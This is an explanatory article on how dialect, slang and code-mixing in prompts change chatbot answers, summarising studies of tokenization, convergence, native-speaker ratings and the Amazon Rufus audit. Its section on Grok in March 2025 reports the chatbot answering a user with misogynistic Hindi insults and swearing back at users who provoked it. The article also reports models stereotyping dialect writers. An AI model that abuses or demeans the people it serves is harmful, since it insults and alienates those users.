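# How dialect and slang in prompts change chatbot answers

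## What are dialect and slang, and how can they affect a chatbot's answer?

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by the people of a region or social group, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Slang is informal vocabulary that belongs to a group or a period, and speakers can use it within any dialect. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept prompts that contain dialect or slang, but their answers to the same request can differ depending on which dialect or slang the user writes in. Researchers have studied this effect mostly in English, and within English mostly in African American English (AAE), which some studies call African American Vernacular English (AAVE). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that AAE has over 30 million speakers.

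Take a harmless request for advice, written in four ways:

| Variety | Request |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | My little brother is always late for school. How can I get him up earlier? |
| AAE | My lil brother be late for school. How I'm gon get him up earlier? |
| Singlish | My small brother always late for school leh. How to wake him up earlier ah? |
| Hindi mixed with English | Mera chhota bhai hamesha school ke liye late ho jata hai. Usko early kaise uthaun? |

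All of these versions describe the same problem and ask for the same help, so an earlier bedtime or an alarm clock on the far side of the room would answer each equally well. They differ in form. Singlish, or colloquial Singapore English, draws on Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil, and the version here drops the verb "is" and ends its sentences with particles. The last version puts English words into Hindi grammar. Linguists call this code-mixing, the use of two or more languages within one message or sentence. Each version, including the standard one, also hints at where the writer comes from.

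Register is the level of formality a speaker chooses for a situation, and it is separate from dialect. An AAE speaker, for example, writes differently to a friend than to a bank. In the AAE request, "be late" is dialect grammar, while "lil" is an informal spelling that almost any English speaker might use in a text message. If an experiment changes both dialect and register at once, researchers cannot tell which one affected the chatbot's answer.

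The standard variety is the one that schools, publishers and governments treat as the norm. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* that no community speaks it in its pure form, and they treat it as an idealisation modelled on written language. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) follows earlier linguists in attributing its authority to politics and economics rather than to any natural superiority.

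Dialects have their own rules, so linguists do not regard them as failed attempts at the standard. In AAE the uninflected "be" marks a habit, so "she be singing" means that she sings regularly, not that she is singing now. Speakers cannot use it everywhere standard English has "is", so it is possible to get it wrong. A reader who takes "be late" for a mistake misses the meaning that the standard version expresses with "always". After a school board in Oakland, California, decided to take AAE into account in teaching, the Linguistic Society of America (1997), in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue*, called it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". In Discover's *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, the linguist John Rickford explained the vote by citing a founding principle of the field, that linguists describe how people talk and do not judge it. Typing errors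 occur in every variety and are different from dialect features.

### How wording reaches the answer

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) describes the most common method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes and keeps merging pieces that often occur together in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose (about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o). Common spellings end up whole and rare ones stay in fragments. "Doing" may be one token where "doin" is two, "do" and "in". The splits also depend on the sample. "Lmao" was a single token in a vocabulary that Wegmann and colleagues built from tweets, but three in one they built from Wikipedia.

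Dialect does not always use more tokens than standard English. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that in matched texts African American English (AAE) used on average 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English, while Indian and Singaporean English, which rule-based software had generated, used fewer. Real Singlish messages, which include Malay and Hokkien words, might well split differently. The only evidence for code-mixed text is second-hand. *BHARATI* (2026), a paper on tokenizers for classical Indian languages, cites earlier work in which tokenizers trained on a single language produced substantially more fragments than those trained on mixed text.

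The model then predicts a reply one token at a time. If *x* is the whole prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the probability of a reply is

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

A chatbot calculates the probability of each token in its answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. A "leh" or a "be" in the prompt is therefore part of every calculation. Early differences also carry forward, because a casual opening makes a casual second sentence more likely. Any change in how a prompt is written can change the answer in this way, though the model may calculate nearly the same probabilities for both versions.

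Yang's measurements give mixed evidence on whether models process AAE and standard English versions of the same text alike. A program that represents the meaning of texts as lists of numbers gave AAE tweets and their standard English rewrites a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But in nine chat models, a simple classifier could identify from the model's internal state, at the point of answering, whether the question was in AAE or standard English with more than 99% accuracy. Information about the dialect is therefore still present when the answer begins, though this alone does not prove that the model uses it.

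Yang also forced the nine models to read text character by character, which removes the uneven splitting. The gap in accuracy between AAE and standard English widened in five models and narrowed in four. So the way the tokenizer splits a prompt does not fully explain the gap. But the models had been trained on ordinary tokens, so uneven splitting during training could still have contributed to it.

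Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, a study of Korean dialects, Han (2026) could not get repeatable output even with the random choice switched off, and reported the median of three runs. Different replies to a single pair of prompts are therefore weak evidence of a dialect effect, and anyone testing for one needs many pairs.

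### Where in the system style can matter

In pretraining, the first stage of building a chatbot, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Ugwuanyi argues that such collections over-represent formal writing and the English of countries like Britain and the United States. Developers also usually filter out toxic material before training, and if the filter mistakes dialect for abuse, the model has even less dialect to learn from.

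Next comes instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example requests with good answers. This teaches it to answer a question where it might otherwise just continue the text. If few of the example requests were in dialect, the model would have little training in how to handle them.

After that, people compare candidate answers, and a separate reward model learns to score answers as those people would. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the aim as reproducing preferred responses while penalising undesirable ones. Raters who prefer standard English can pass that preference on to the reward model. Yang found that eight of ten reward models scored matched AAE and standard texts differently, and which version scored higher depended on the task.

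Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. By the account in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, developers add examples of appropriate refusals and often a second reward model for safety, which they combine with the first in a weighted sum:

R = αR(helpful) + (1 − α)R(safety)

The handbook gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for α. Too much weight on safety makes a model decline harmless requests. A model that has learned to recognise a harmful request in one wording may not recognise it in another dialect, and it may mistake innocent slang for harm.

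Finally, filters, also called guardrails, are separate classifiers that check the prompt, the answer, or both, and block what they score as harmful. A filter designed for one language may misread slang or another language. When a user sends a prompt, only the filters and the finished model run; the reward model affects the answer only through what the chatbot learned from it. A block by a filter and a refusal by the model can look the same to the user, which makes it hard to tell from outside which one occurred.

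### Four things that can change

Dialect and slang can change a chatbot's answer in several ways. In the case of the late brother, the style might differ, with the reply to the Singlish version coming back in Singlish or in standard English. Linguists call it convergence when a reply moves towards the user's own way of writing. The quality might also differ, if the chatbot misreads the question or offers thinner advice. The reply might reflect a judgment about the writer, for instance by assuming a chaotic household and recommending a social worker, when the reply to the standard version suggested an alarm clock. Or the chatbot might not help at all, either refusing outright (a hard refusal) or evading the question (a soft refusal).

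These outcomes need separate measurements because each can change without the others. In one study, Fleisig and colleagues counted dialect features in ChatGPT's replies. In another, native speakers rated replies for qualities such as comprehension, warmth and condescension. A standard English reply to a Singlish prompt contains few Singlish features, but it may still be just what the user wanted.

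### The matched-guise test

To find out whether dialect by itself changes an outcome, a researcher has to keep everything else the same. The classic method is the matched-guise test, which Wallace Lambert and his colleagues at McGill University introduced in the 1960s. They recorded bilingual speakers reading passages in French and English, and asked people in Montreal to rate each voice for traits such as intelligence, dependability and likability. The listeners did not know they were hearing the same person twice. Any difference in the ratings therefore had to come from the language, or from attitudes towards the people who speak it.

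The version for language models replaces voices with text. The researcher takes the same content in two varieties, submits each version in a fresh conversation, asks the same question about it, and averages the difference over *N* pairs:

effect = (1/*N*) × Σ [*f*(dialect version of text *i*) − *f*(standard version of text *i*)]

Here *f* is what the study measures, such as a rating of the writer's intelligence, or a score of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The prompt does not state the writer's race or nationality, so the wording is the only cue. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that Valentin Hofmann and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024, using 2,019 AAE tweets and standard English versions written by crowd workers.

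These comparisons are only reliable if the paired texts differ in dialect and nothing else. Critics of the original test objected that a speaker's natural dialect isn't comparable to a performed one. A similar problem applies to text, because someone rewriting a tweet in standard English may also make it more formal or polite, or slightly change its meaning. Models may also do worse on dialect simply because it is unfamiliar, as with any unusual text. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding typing errors to standard English problems until the text was at least as hard for the model to predict as the AAE versions. Of the three models tested, the larger ones still did worse on AAE. This suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the full explanation, although the models date from 2024.

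### Natural and synthetic dialect

The source of the dialect text also matters. The four requests about the late brother are invented, and a native speaker of any of these varieties might phrase them differently. Much of the data in this field has a similar weakness.

The most authentic material is what speakers wrote or said for their own purposes. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) uses two such collections, CORAAL, which has 272 transcribed interviews, and TwitterAAE, which has 1.1 million tweets. Fleisig and colleagues used personal letters for several varieties and text messages for Singaporean English. Natural text also has drawbacks. It has no matching version in standard English, and the people who produced it were not addressing a chatbot. In the case of TwitterAAE, its creators had to infer from location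 and other data who was likely to be writing AAE.

Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in coding, mathematics, logic and planning. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that they kept the essential information. This produced pairs of problems that differ in dialect but have the same known answer, though hardly anyone would ask such questions on their own.

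Producing dialect text with rules is far cheaper. *Multi-VALUE* (2022), the generator behind many of these studies, changes the grammar of standard sentences according to documented features of each dialect. Native speakers judged its individual rules, and every rule scored above 81% accuracy. But a sentence can be grammatical in a dialect and still be one that nobody would write. Wegmann and colleagues give the example "Where can I find me ethical hackers?", in which a rule added one dialect feature and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

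Language models can also do the conversion. *DialectLLM* (2026) has them apply grammatical rules one at a time, which makes each change more likely to be correct. Lin and colleagues object that a model used as a translator may introduce the biases being studied. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reduces that risk by starting with 17,479 real AAE tweets and having a model translate them into standard English, so only the standard half of each pair is synthetic.

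In Lin and colleagues' experiments, results depended on whether rules or speakers produced the dialect. When rules inserted AAE grammar into the standard problems, models generally did worse as the features grew denser, but even the highest density lowered scores less than the speakers' own rewriting. The speakers had also changed whole phrases, such as writing "wrap it up" for "encode the answer", which grammar rules don't do. On this evidence, studies that use rule-made dialect probably understate how much worse models do with real speakers' prompts. However, a freer rewrite can also make a problem vaguer, and the checks may not have caught every such case, so some of the extra loss could come from missing information rather than dialect.

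Synthetic data can also make a model look better than it is. Han trained one model on real Korean dialect and others on dialect generated by rules, then measured how much of the improvement from real data the synthetic data could recover. When Han scored the models with a list of regional marker words, the best synthetic version recovered 92% of the gain in dialect wording and 119% of the gain in matching the right region, which would mean it matched regions better than the model trained on real dialect. It recovered only 72% when scored against sentences that people had written. The marker-word scores were inflated because the rules could insert every word on the scoring list. When Han withheld a fifth of the markers from the rules and scored a model on those alone, recovery of dialect wording fell from 92% to 8%.

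## Do chatbots answer in the style they are addressed in?

Chatbots readily copy some parts of a user's style and barely copy others. They tend to reuse the user's nouns, and they use more negations after a message that contains one. They rarely reproduce the grammar of a dialect, at least when they aren't told to. A user who writes "My lil brother be late for school" can expect a reply that mentions the brother and school but uses mostly standard English.

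People also converge on each other's style. This is part of what linguists call accommodation, which they regard as largely unconscious and have found in pronunciation, grammar and word choice. Speakers do it partly for social reasons, such as getting on with someone. Nobody has shown that language models have comparable motives, so similar amounts of convergence in a person and a model may have different causes.

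### How to measure convergence

A "not" in a reply to a message that contains "not" proves little, since many replies contain "not" anyway. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, deals with this by subtracting the replier's usual rate, using a formula from earlier research on human conversation. If A writes a message, B replies, and *t* is some feature of the wording, then

Conv(B → A, *t*) = P(B's reply has *t* | A's message had *t*) − P(B's reply has *t*)

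Suppose a user and a chatbot have 1,000 exchanges, and 200 of the user's messages contain a negation such as "not" or "never". Of the chatbot's replies to those 200 messages, 120 contain a negation, a probability of 0.60. Of all 1,000 replies, 400 contain one, a probability of 0.40. The score is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A score of zero would mean the user's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean the chatbot was less likely to use a negation after the user had used one.

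Scores for different features are hard to compare, because the highest possible score is 1 minus the overall probability that a reply contains the feature. If 95% of a chatbot's replies contain an article ("a", "an" or "the"), its score for articles cannot exceed 0.05, however closely it follows the user. A particular noun is much rarer in replies, so its score can be much higher.

### ChatGPT and its users

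Blevins applied the formula to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The conversations are with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Turkish and Chinese.

The study scored function words (such as pronouns, articles and prepositions) and the 100 most common nouns. In English it counted only nouns with at least one synonym, so that the chatbot had a choice, such as "brother" or "sibling" in a reply about the late brother. For comparison, the study used two collections of conversations between people. One was DailyDialog, a set of everyday dialogues by learners of English, and the other came from a chat channel where users of the Ubuntu operating system help each other.

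| Who is replying (English) | Function words, average | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to a user | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| A user to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People asking for help with Ubuntu | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT converged on its users more than they converged on it, about twice as much in function words (0.068 against 0.035) and about three times as much in nouns (0.442 against 0.141). The users adapted to ChatGPT much as people adapt to each other, except that they followed its negations more. The three negation scores between people are too close to zero to count as convergence.

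The task alone is unlikely to explain the gap in nouns. It could explain some of it, because someone who answers a question about school has to mention school, while the person who asked can change the subject. But in the Ubuntu conversations, where one person also asks and the other helps, both sides scored about 0.10. Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. A reply of several paragraphs has more chances to repeat a noun than a one-line chat message, and the human conversations don't control for this. The English WildChat sample contains 12.8 million tokens and the Ubuntu sample 1.2 million, although both have 5,000 conversations with the same average number of turns.

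The asymmetry appeared in all eight languages. ChatGPT's score for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, while its users' score ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian. English fell in the middle, which counts against the idea that convergence simply reflects the amount of training text in each language.

Convergence did not increase steadily during a conversation either. Of the 32 trends across turns that Blevins tested, only ten were statistically significant, some upward and some downward. This suggests that ChatGPT follows a user's wording about as closely in its first reply as in later ones.

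All of these results come from one company's models. Blevins cites parallel work by Chen and colleagues that found a similar asymmetry in English conversations with GPT-4o, a newer model from the same company.

### Models in place of human speakers

WildChat cannot show how a person would have answered the same message. To compare models with people, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had models take over one speaker's part in existing English dialogues. They used 707 conversations from DailyDialog, 1,000 from film scripts and 1,000 interviews from the American radio network NPR. The model read at least the first five turns and then wrote that speaker's lines from the sixth turn on. The researchers compared each of its lines with the original human line and with a random line from elsewhere in the same collection.

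They tested sixteen models on three collections, which gives 48 cases. The models were four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, with a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version of every size.

This study measured how much a reply resembled the message before it in length, function words, repeated proper nouns and the share of new words, rather than using the formula above. For length, the score was 1 − |*a* − *b*|/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two lengths. A 10-word reply to a 30-word message scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5, and a reply of equal length scores 1.

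The models adapted to the conversation. Their replies were closer to the previous message than a random line was in 39 of the 48 cases for length, 44 for function words, 41 for reused words and all 48 for proper nouns. They were also closer than the human's reply in 30 cases for length and 38 for reused words, but in only 17 for proper nouns. For function words, that count ranged from 5 to 27 cases, depending on the class of word.

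Some of this apparent convergence comes from the way it is measured. When a customer in a DailyDialog conversation said "I will take ten", the original reply offered to add "some" baby's breath, while the pretrained Llama model asked whether the customer wanted delivery. Llama's reply counts as the closer match in quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many") because neither it nor the customer's line contains one. The model used few quantifiers whatever the other speaker had said, and most lines in the dialogues had none, so its replies often matched without any adaptation. The later formula avoids this problem by subtracting the usual rate.

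Instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the chatbots people use, generally converged less on the other speaker's style than pretrained ones did. They also matched the other speaker's use of some classes of function words less than humans did. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used so many conjunctions that it often failed to match partners who used few. But instruction-tuned models repeated proper nouns more often than people did, taking them mostly from the latest message.

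Blevins and her colleagues suspect that pretraining causes the convergence. Many pretraining documents have a single author and a consistent style, so models learn to continue a text in the same style. The stronger convergence of pretrained models fits this explanation, but the study did not test it by changing the training data. The setting was also artificial, since the study used film scripts and interviews instead of chatbot requests and cut each reply off at 40 tokens.

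### Which dialect features survive in replies

Neither of these studies looked at dialect, but the first of two studies in the 2024 paper by Fleisig and colleagues did, and its results seem at first to contradict theirs. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English, on everyday subjects such as personal news and travel tips, and told it to respond directly to the writer. They chose ten distinctive features of each variety, mostly grammatical, and two reviewers counted them in the messages and replies. The figures below are averages of the two reviewers' counts.

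| Variety of English | Share kept | Features in replies | Features in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 230 | 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 | 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 | 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 | 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 | 26 |
| African American | 3% | 2 | 63 |
| Scottish | 3% | 1 | 37 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1 | 40 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1 | 51 |

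The figures for the last five varieties are each based on one or two features, so their order means little. The gap between the two standard varieties and the other eight is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

GPT-3.5 writes something close to Standard American English by default, so its replies contain features such as the "-s" in "that helps" whether or not the user's message does. Fleisig and colleagues' 78% for Standard American English does not subtract this default rate, so it does not show that the model mirrors its users. A chatbot that ignored its users' style completely would still keep most of the American features. The British figure has a similar explanation. Of the nine British features that survived in at least one reply, eight were grammatical features that American English shares, and the ninth was vocabulary. British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages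 but only about 5% of the replies.

For the other eight varieties, GPT-3.5 never introduced a feature that the message lacked, so the default rate is close to zero. Converted roughly to Blevins's scale, with about 50 messages and ten features per variety, the scores would range from about 0.02 for Jamaican English to 0.14 for Indian English. These are better compared with ChatGPT's 0.442 for nouns, which are also rare in replies overall, than with the average of 0.068 for function words, which are too common to score much higher.

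Even these low figures overstate how often the replies used dialect grammar, because they include vocabulary, which carried over more often than any other kind of feature. One Kenyan writer mentioned beer, music and "nyawa-choma", a dish of grilled meat, and GPT-3.5 repeated the dish's name as "nyama choma". Kenyan English also allows speakers to leave out articles, as in "All I wish you is happy stay". Nineteen of the Kenyan messages left out articles, but only one reply did.

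The two lines of research are compatible because models readily copy a prompt's words and topics but rarely its dialect grammar. A chatbot can hardly answer a question about *nyama choma* without naming the dish, but it can easily use articles that the question left out. If a prompt in dialect changes the content of an answer, copied vocabulary may therefore explain part of the change.

Fleisig and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 kept more features of varieties with more potential speakers. They suggest this is because the model was trained on more text in these varieties. This is plausible, but the correlation is based on eight varieties, and a country's population is a crude estimate of how much dialect text is in a model's training data.

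GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones are better at dialect vocabulary. When leading models rewrote standard English into dialect for *DialectLLM*, they used dialect words and spellings consistently but tended to fall back on grammar that is acceptable in Standard American English, even when the prompt told them not to. This supports the same division between words and grammar, although rewriting a text on instruction is a different task from replying to a user.

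Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, describe current models as understanding many varieties but answering in "flattened Standard American English". They cite Fleisig and colleagues for this, so it is not a second measurement. Their experiments show that training can change the default. They trained three small models further on texts in 18 varieties of English, and then on examples and rewards for Australian, Indian or Northern British English. In tests of one of the three, annotators reliably recognised the output as dialect. But the training method that most strongly favoured a high count of dialect features produced the fewest recognisable ones, so a model can score well on an automatic count without sounding much like a speaker of the dialect.

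A chatbot is not necessarily wrong to answer a dialect prompt in standard grammar. The linguists who worked on *DialectLLM* marked up to 90% of a dialect's listed grammatical features as unsuitable for a chatbot's answers, including features that speakers use all the time.

### Grok and Hindi slang in March 2025

In mid-March 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, publicly answered slang with slang. A user asked it in English to name their "10 best mutuals", meaning accounts that follow and engage with each other. When Grok didn't answer, the user posted again and addressed it with a Hindi expletive. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Goes Desi* reported that Grok then told the user to chill and gave the list, replying in colloquial Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The reply kept the phrase "10 best mutuals" in English within the Hindi sentence.

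Grok's reply also contained misogynistic insults in Hindi and drew two million views, according to the BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India*. Other users began to provoke Grok deliberately. Aryan (2025) reported in *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India* that it swore back in Hindi and other Indian languages when they wrote to it that way.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology contacted X. Government sources said they wanted "to find out why it is happening", according to The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025). An official told Agrawal (2025), in *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses*, that the ministry wanted to understand why Grok could produce profanity in Indian languages, including Hindi in Latin letters, and whether the user, xAI or X was responsible.

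Several causes are possible, and more than one may have contributed.

Grok replied in Hindi slang after the user switched to a Hindi expletive, which is consistent with tone matching. A later incident shows that xAI sometimes instructed Grok to match tone. After Grok posted offensive replies on 8 July 2025, its account on X published an explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced. It said tests had traced the problem to several lines in Grok's instructions, including "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" and an order to reflect these in the response. According to the statement, such lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, even unsavoury ones, when it should have answered responsibly or declined. The statement does not show that Grok had the same instructions in March.

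The user's insult may have mattered more than the language it was in. The second message was both Hindi and abusive, and nobody published a comparison that separates the two. That would require at least four versions of the message, polite and abusive in both English and Hindi, with many replies to each. The Wire also noted officials' complaints that the prompts behind Grok's replies were not always visible.

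Grok's persona may also explain the rude replies. Musk had promised an edgy, unfiltered chatbot, and the BBC traced much of its snarky tone to the comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. But unlike tone matching, a persona that could produce rude replies in any language does not by itself explain why these were in Hindi.

The ministry's question about Indian languages suggests that xAI's safeguards may have caught abuse in English but missed it in Hindi. The evidence for this is thin. In April 2025 the broadcaster DW interviewed Grok in English and told it to be "unfiltered". The transcript in *Unfiltered with Grok* (Kapoor, 2025) includes the words "bullshit" and "shitty", so Grok also swore in English. But those words are much milder than misogynistic insults, and a filter could reasonably allow them while blocking the insults. Finding out whether the filtering differs would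 require a test with insults of equal severity in both languages.

Nikhil Pahwa, who edits the technology policy site MediaNama, offered another explanation, telling the BBC that Grok mirrors the abuse on X because it learned from the whole platform. A senior Indian official made much the same argument to Aryan. This would explain how Grok learned Hindi insults but not why it used them in these replies, since a model can learn a word in pretraining and later learn to avoid it.

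The cause was never publicly established. Grok itself posted "I was just having fun, but lost control", but a chatbot generates such a line like any other reply, so it is not evidence of what happened inside the system. News coverage includes no explanation from xAI of the March replies, and the company did not answer DW's questions. On 20 March government sources told India TV (2025) that the ministry had sent no notice to X or Grok and was still working out which law, if any, the replies had broken. At the end of the month an official told Aryan that the government would decide on measures if it found violations, and the coverage reports no later finding. The ministry did send X a formal notice about Grok on 2 January 2026, but it concerned obscene and sexually explicit images (Storyboard18, *MeitY issues notice to X over misuse of Grok AI*, 2026).

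## Are the answers worse when the prompt is in dialect?

Answers are usually somewhat worse when the prompt is in dialect. On problems with a known answer, most chatbots score a few percentage points lower when the problem is in African American English (AAE), and a recent OpenAI model still shows a gap of about three points. Native speakers of several dialects also rated ChatGPT's replies as more condescending and stereotyping than speakers of standard English did, although that comparison has real weaknesses. A single grammatical feature caused the largest failure in the published tests, which occurred in a shopping assistant.

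### What native speakers thought of ChatGPT's replies

In the second study of their 2024 paper, Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to rate ChatGPT's replies to messages in their own variety. They recruited at least 11 raters per variety, and 14 on average, through the survey site Prolific. Each rater read twelve messages and scored the reply to each from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including comprehension of the message, condescension, warmth, and how much the reply reflected stereotypes about the variety or its speakers. The study collected 879 rated examples.

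Of each rater's 12 replies, six came from GPT-3.5 Turbo instructed simply to answer as the recipient of the message. Three came from GPT-3.5 instructed to match the sender's dialect, formality and tone, and three came from GPT-4 with the same instruction. The researchers did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to match the sender.

The paper's sample rating form includes a reply to a Jamaican English letter from someone settling in at a new home and school. The reply is chatty, in informal but nearly standard English, and responds to the letter's news point by point. ChatGPT writes, "Shame about aunty Vina, but these things happen," and reports that Mama and eight other named people are doing well, which it had no way of knowing. The form doesn't show which of the three conditions produced this reply. A rater could easily find it warm and still think "these things happen" a little dismissive.

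The table gives the average results for the eight varieties other than Standard American and Standard British English.

| Quality | GPT-3.5 by default, compared with its replies to standard English | GPT-3.5 imitating, compared with its default | GPT-4 imitating, compared with GPT-3.5 imitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 19% worse | 10% worse | 14% worse |
| Demeaning content | 25% worse | no significant change | almost unchanged |
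| Comprehension | 9% worse | 6% worse | 10% better |
| Condescension | 15% worse | no significant change | no significant change |
| Naturalness | 8% worse | no significant change | no significant change |
| Warmth | similar | no significant change | 7% better |

These percentages compare average scores, so 19% does not mean that a fifth of the replies contained a stereotype. If the average for standard English were 2.0 on the five-point scale, a 19% increase would bring it to about 2.4.

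Behind the averages, ratings also differed between varieties. Raters found the replies to Indian and Jamaican English the most demeaning, and those to Jamaican and Singaporean English particularly condescending. AAE was an exception for stereotyping, as its speakers rated the replies no more stereotyped than speakers of standard English did. Fleisig and colleagues did not expect this and wondered whether OpenAI had worked on AAE specifically, but they had no evidence that it had.

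However, raters generally found replies to prompts in varieties other than Standard American English more respectful, by about 10% on average. The researchers suggest that people may find a reply in standard English respectful in itself. If so, the same formal wording could raise the respect score while lowering the naturalness score.

### Why GPT-4 understood more but stereotyped more

Raters answered separate questions about comprehension and stereotyping, so GPT-4 could improve on one and do worse on the other. A reply can respond correctly to everything in a letter and still caricature its writer. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's replies seemed more stereotyped than GPT-3.5's because GPT-4 was better at producing the features of a dialect. One Singaporean rater described the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply as "slightly cringeworthy".

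The results for standard English fit this explanation. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the imitator, stereotyping rose by 39% in replies to the two standard varieties and by 14% in replies to the other eight. Demeaning content rose by 25% for the standard varieties and 1% for the others. A model told to match a British writer's dialect can exaggerate that too, which would produce this pattern. The gap between standard English and the other varieties narrowed only because the replies to standard English got worse. The explanation is untested because the researchers counted dialect features only in GPT-3.5's default replies, so they could not check whether replies with more features seemed more stereotyped.

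In a summary of their work for the website AIhub, Fleisig and colleagues concluded that larger, newer models "don't automatically solve dialect discrimination" and might make it worse. Their evidence supports this for models told to imitate the user's writing. It doesn't show how GPT-4 replied to dialect speakers without that instruction, which is how most people would have used it.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

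The most serious objection is that the study used different kinds of messages for different varieties of English. The standard English messages were all Reddit posts from forums about American and British cities, while most of the others were personal letters, and the AAE and Singaporean messages were tweets and texts. ChatGPT has many more chances to be condescending when it replies to a relative's letter about money, illness or school than when it answers a stranger's question about a city. Some of the gap between standard English and the other varieties may therefore come from the kind of message, and the study cannot separate that effect from the effect of dialect.

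The raters are a second difficulty. They read on the form that the writer of the message spoke the same variety of English as they did, and that ChatGPT had written the reply. Someone who expects a chatbot to look down on Jamaican English may score its replies more harshly. Hiding the dialect wouldn't work, because a native speaker would recognise it from the first line. Different people also rated different varieties, so if Nigerian and American raters use a five-point scale differently, that would look like a difference between the replies. Most of the raters lived in Europe or North America, where Prolific mainly recruits, and may not have reacted as people in Lagos or Kingston would.

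Each variety has only about 88 rated examples, with no more than two raters per reply. The averages across all eight varieties are statistically significant, but the ranking of individual varieties is much less certain.

These objections mostly affect the comparison between standard English and the other varieties. The comparisons between the three conditions are more reliable, because the same raters judged replies to the same pool of messages in all three. So the finding that imitation increased stereotyping has stronger support than the better-known figures of 19% and 25%. A matched-guise version of the study would remove the problem with the source texts.

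In every condition, ChatGPT was also playing a friend or relative. People more often ask a chatbot for help, and a poor answer to such a request may be wrong as well as badly phrased.

### Amazon's shopping assistant

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested whether prompts in dialect lead to wrong information from Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's shopping app. Rufus answers questions about products and recommends them.

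The researchers began with questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. They kept the standard version of each question and used Multi-VALUE, a rule-based generator, to convert it into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made every version progressively less formal by removing the capital letters, then removing the punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, 120 in each variety.

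Harvey and colleagues typed all of these prompts into the app by hand and cleared the chat history each time. They marked a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked access to the information, and as incorrect if it was factually wrong. For a question about a particular product, a correct reply had to point to the relevant text on the product's page.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. It was also unsure significantly more often in Indian and Singaporean English. The test was weak for Chicano English because the rules left many of the questions unchanged.

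Typing errors made the answers worse, especially in dialect. Prompts that combined dialect and typing errors had the highest rates of unsure and incorrect answers, and Singaporean English with typing errors got significantly worse answers than standard English with typing errors. In one case, a typing error turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", and Rufus explained that these are known for their vintage look. Harvey and colleagues suggest that Rufus could often work out what a misspelt question meant in standard English but was less able to do so in dialect.

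Rufus did worst on questions about a specific product when the question left out "is". On the page for a jacket, the researchers asked "this here jacket machine washable?" and Rufus replied with links to other jackets. When they asked the same question with "is", it gave the fabric and the washing instructions. Across all such product questions, Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time with the verb (6 of 108 prompts) and 69% of the time without it (25 of 36).

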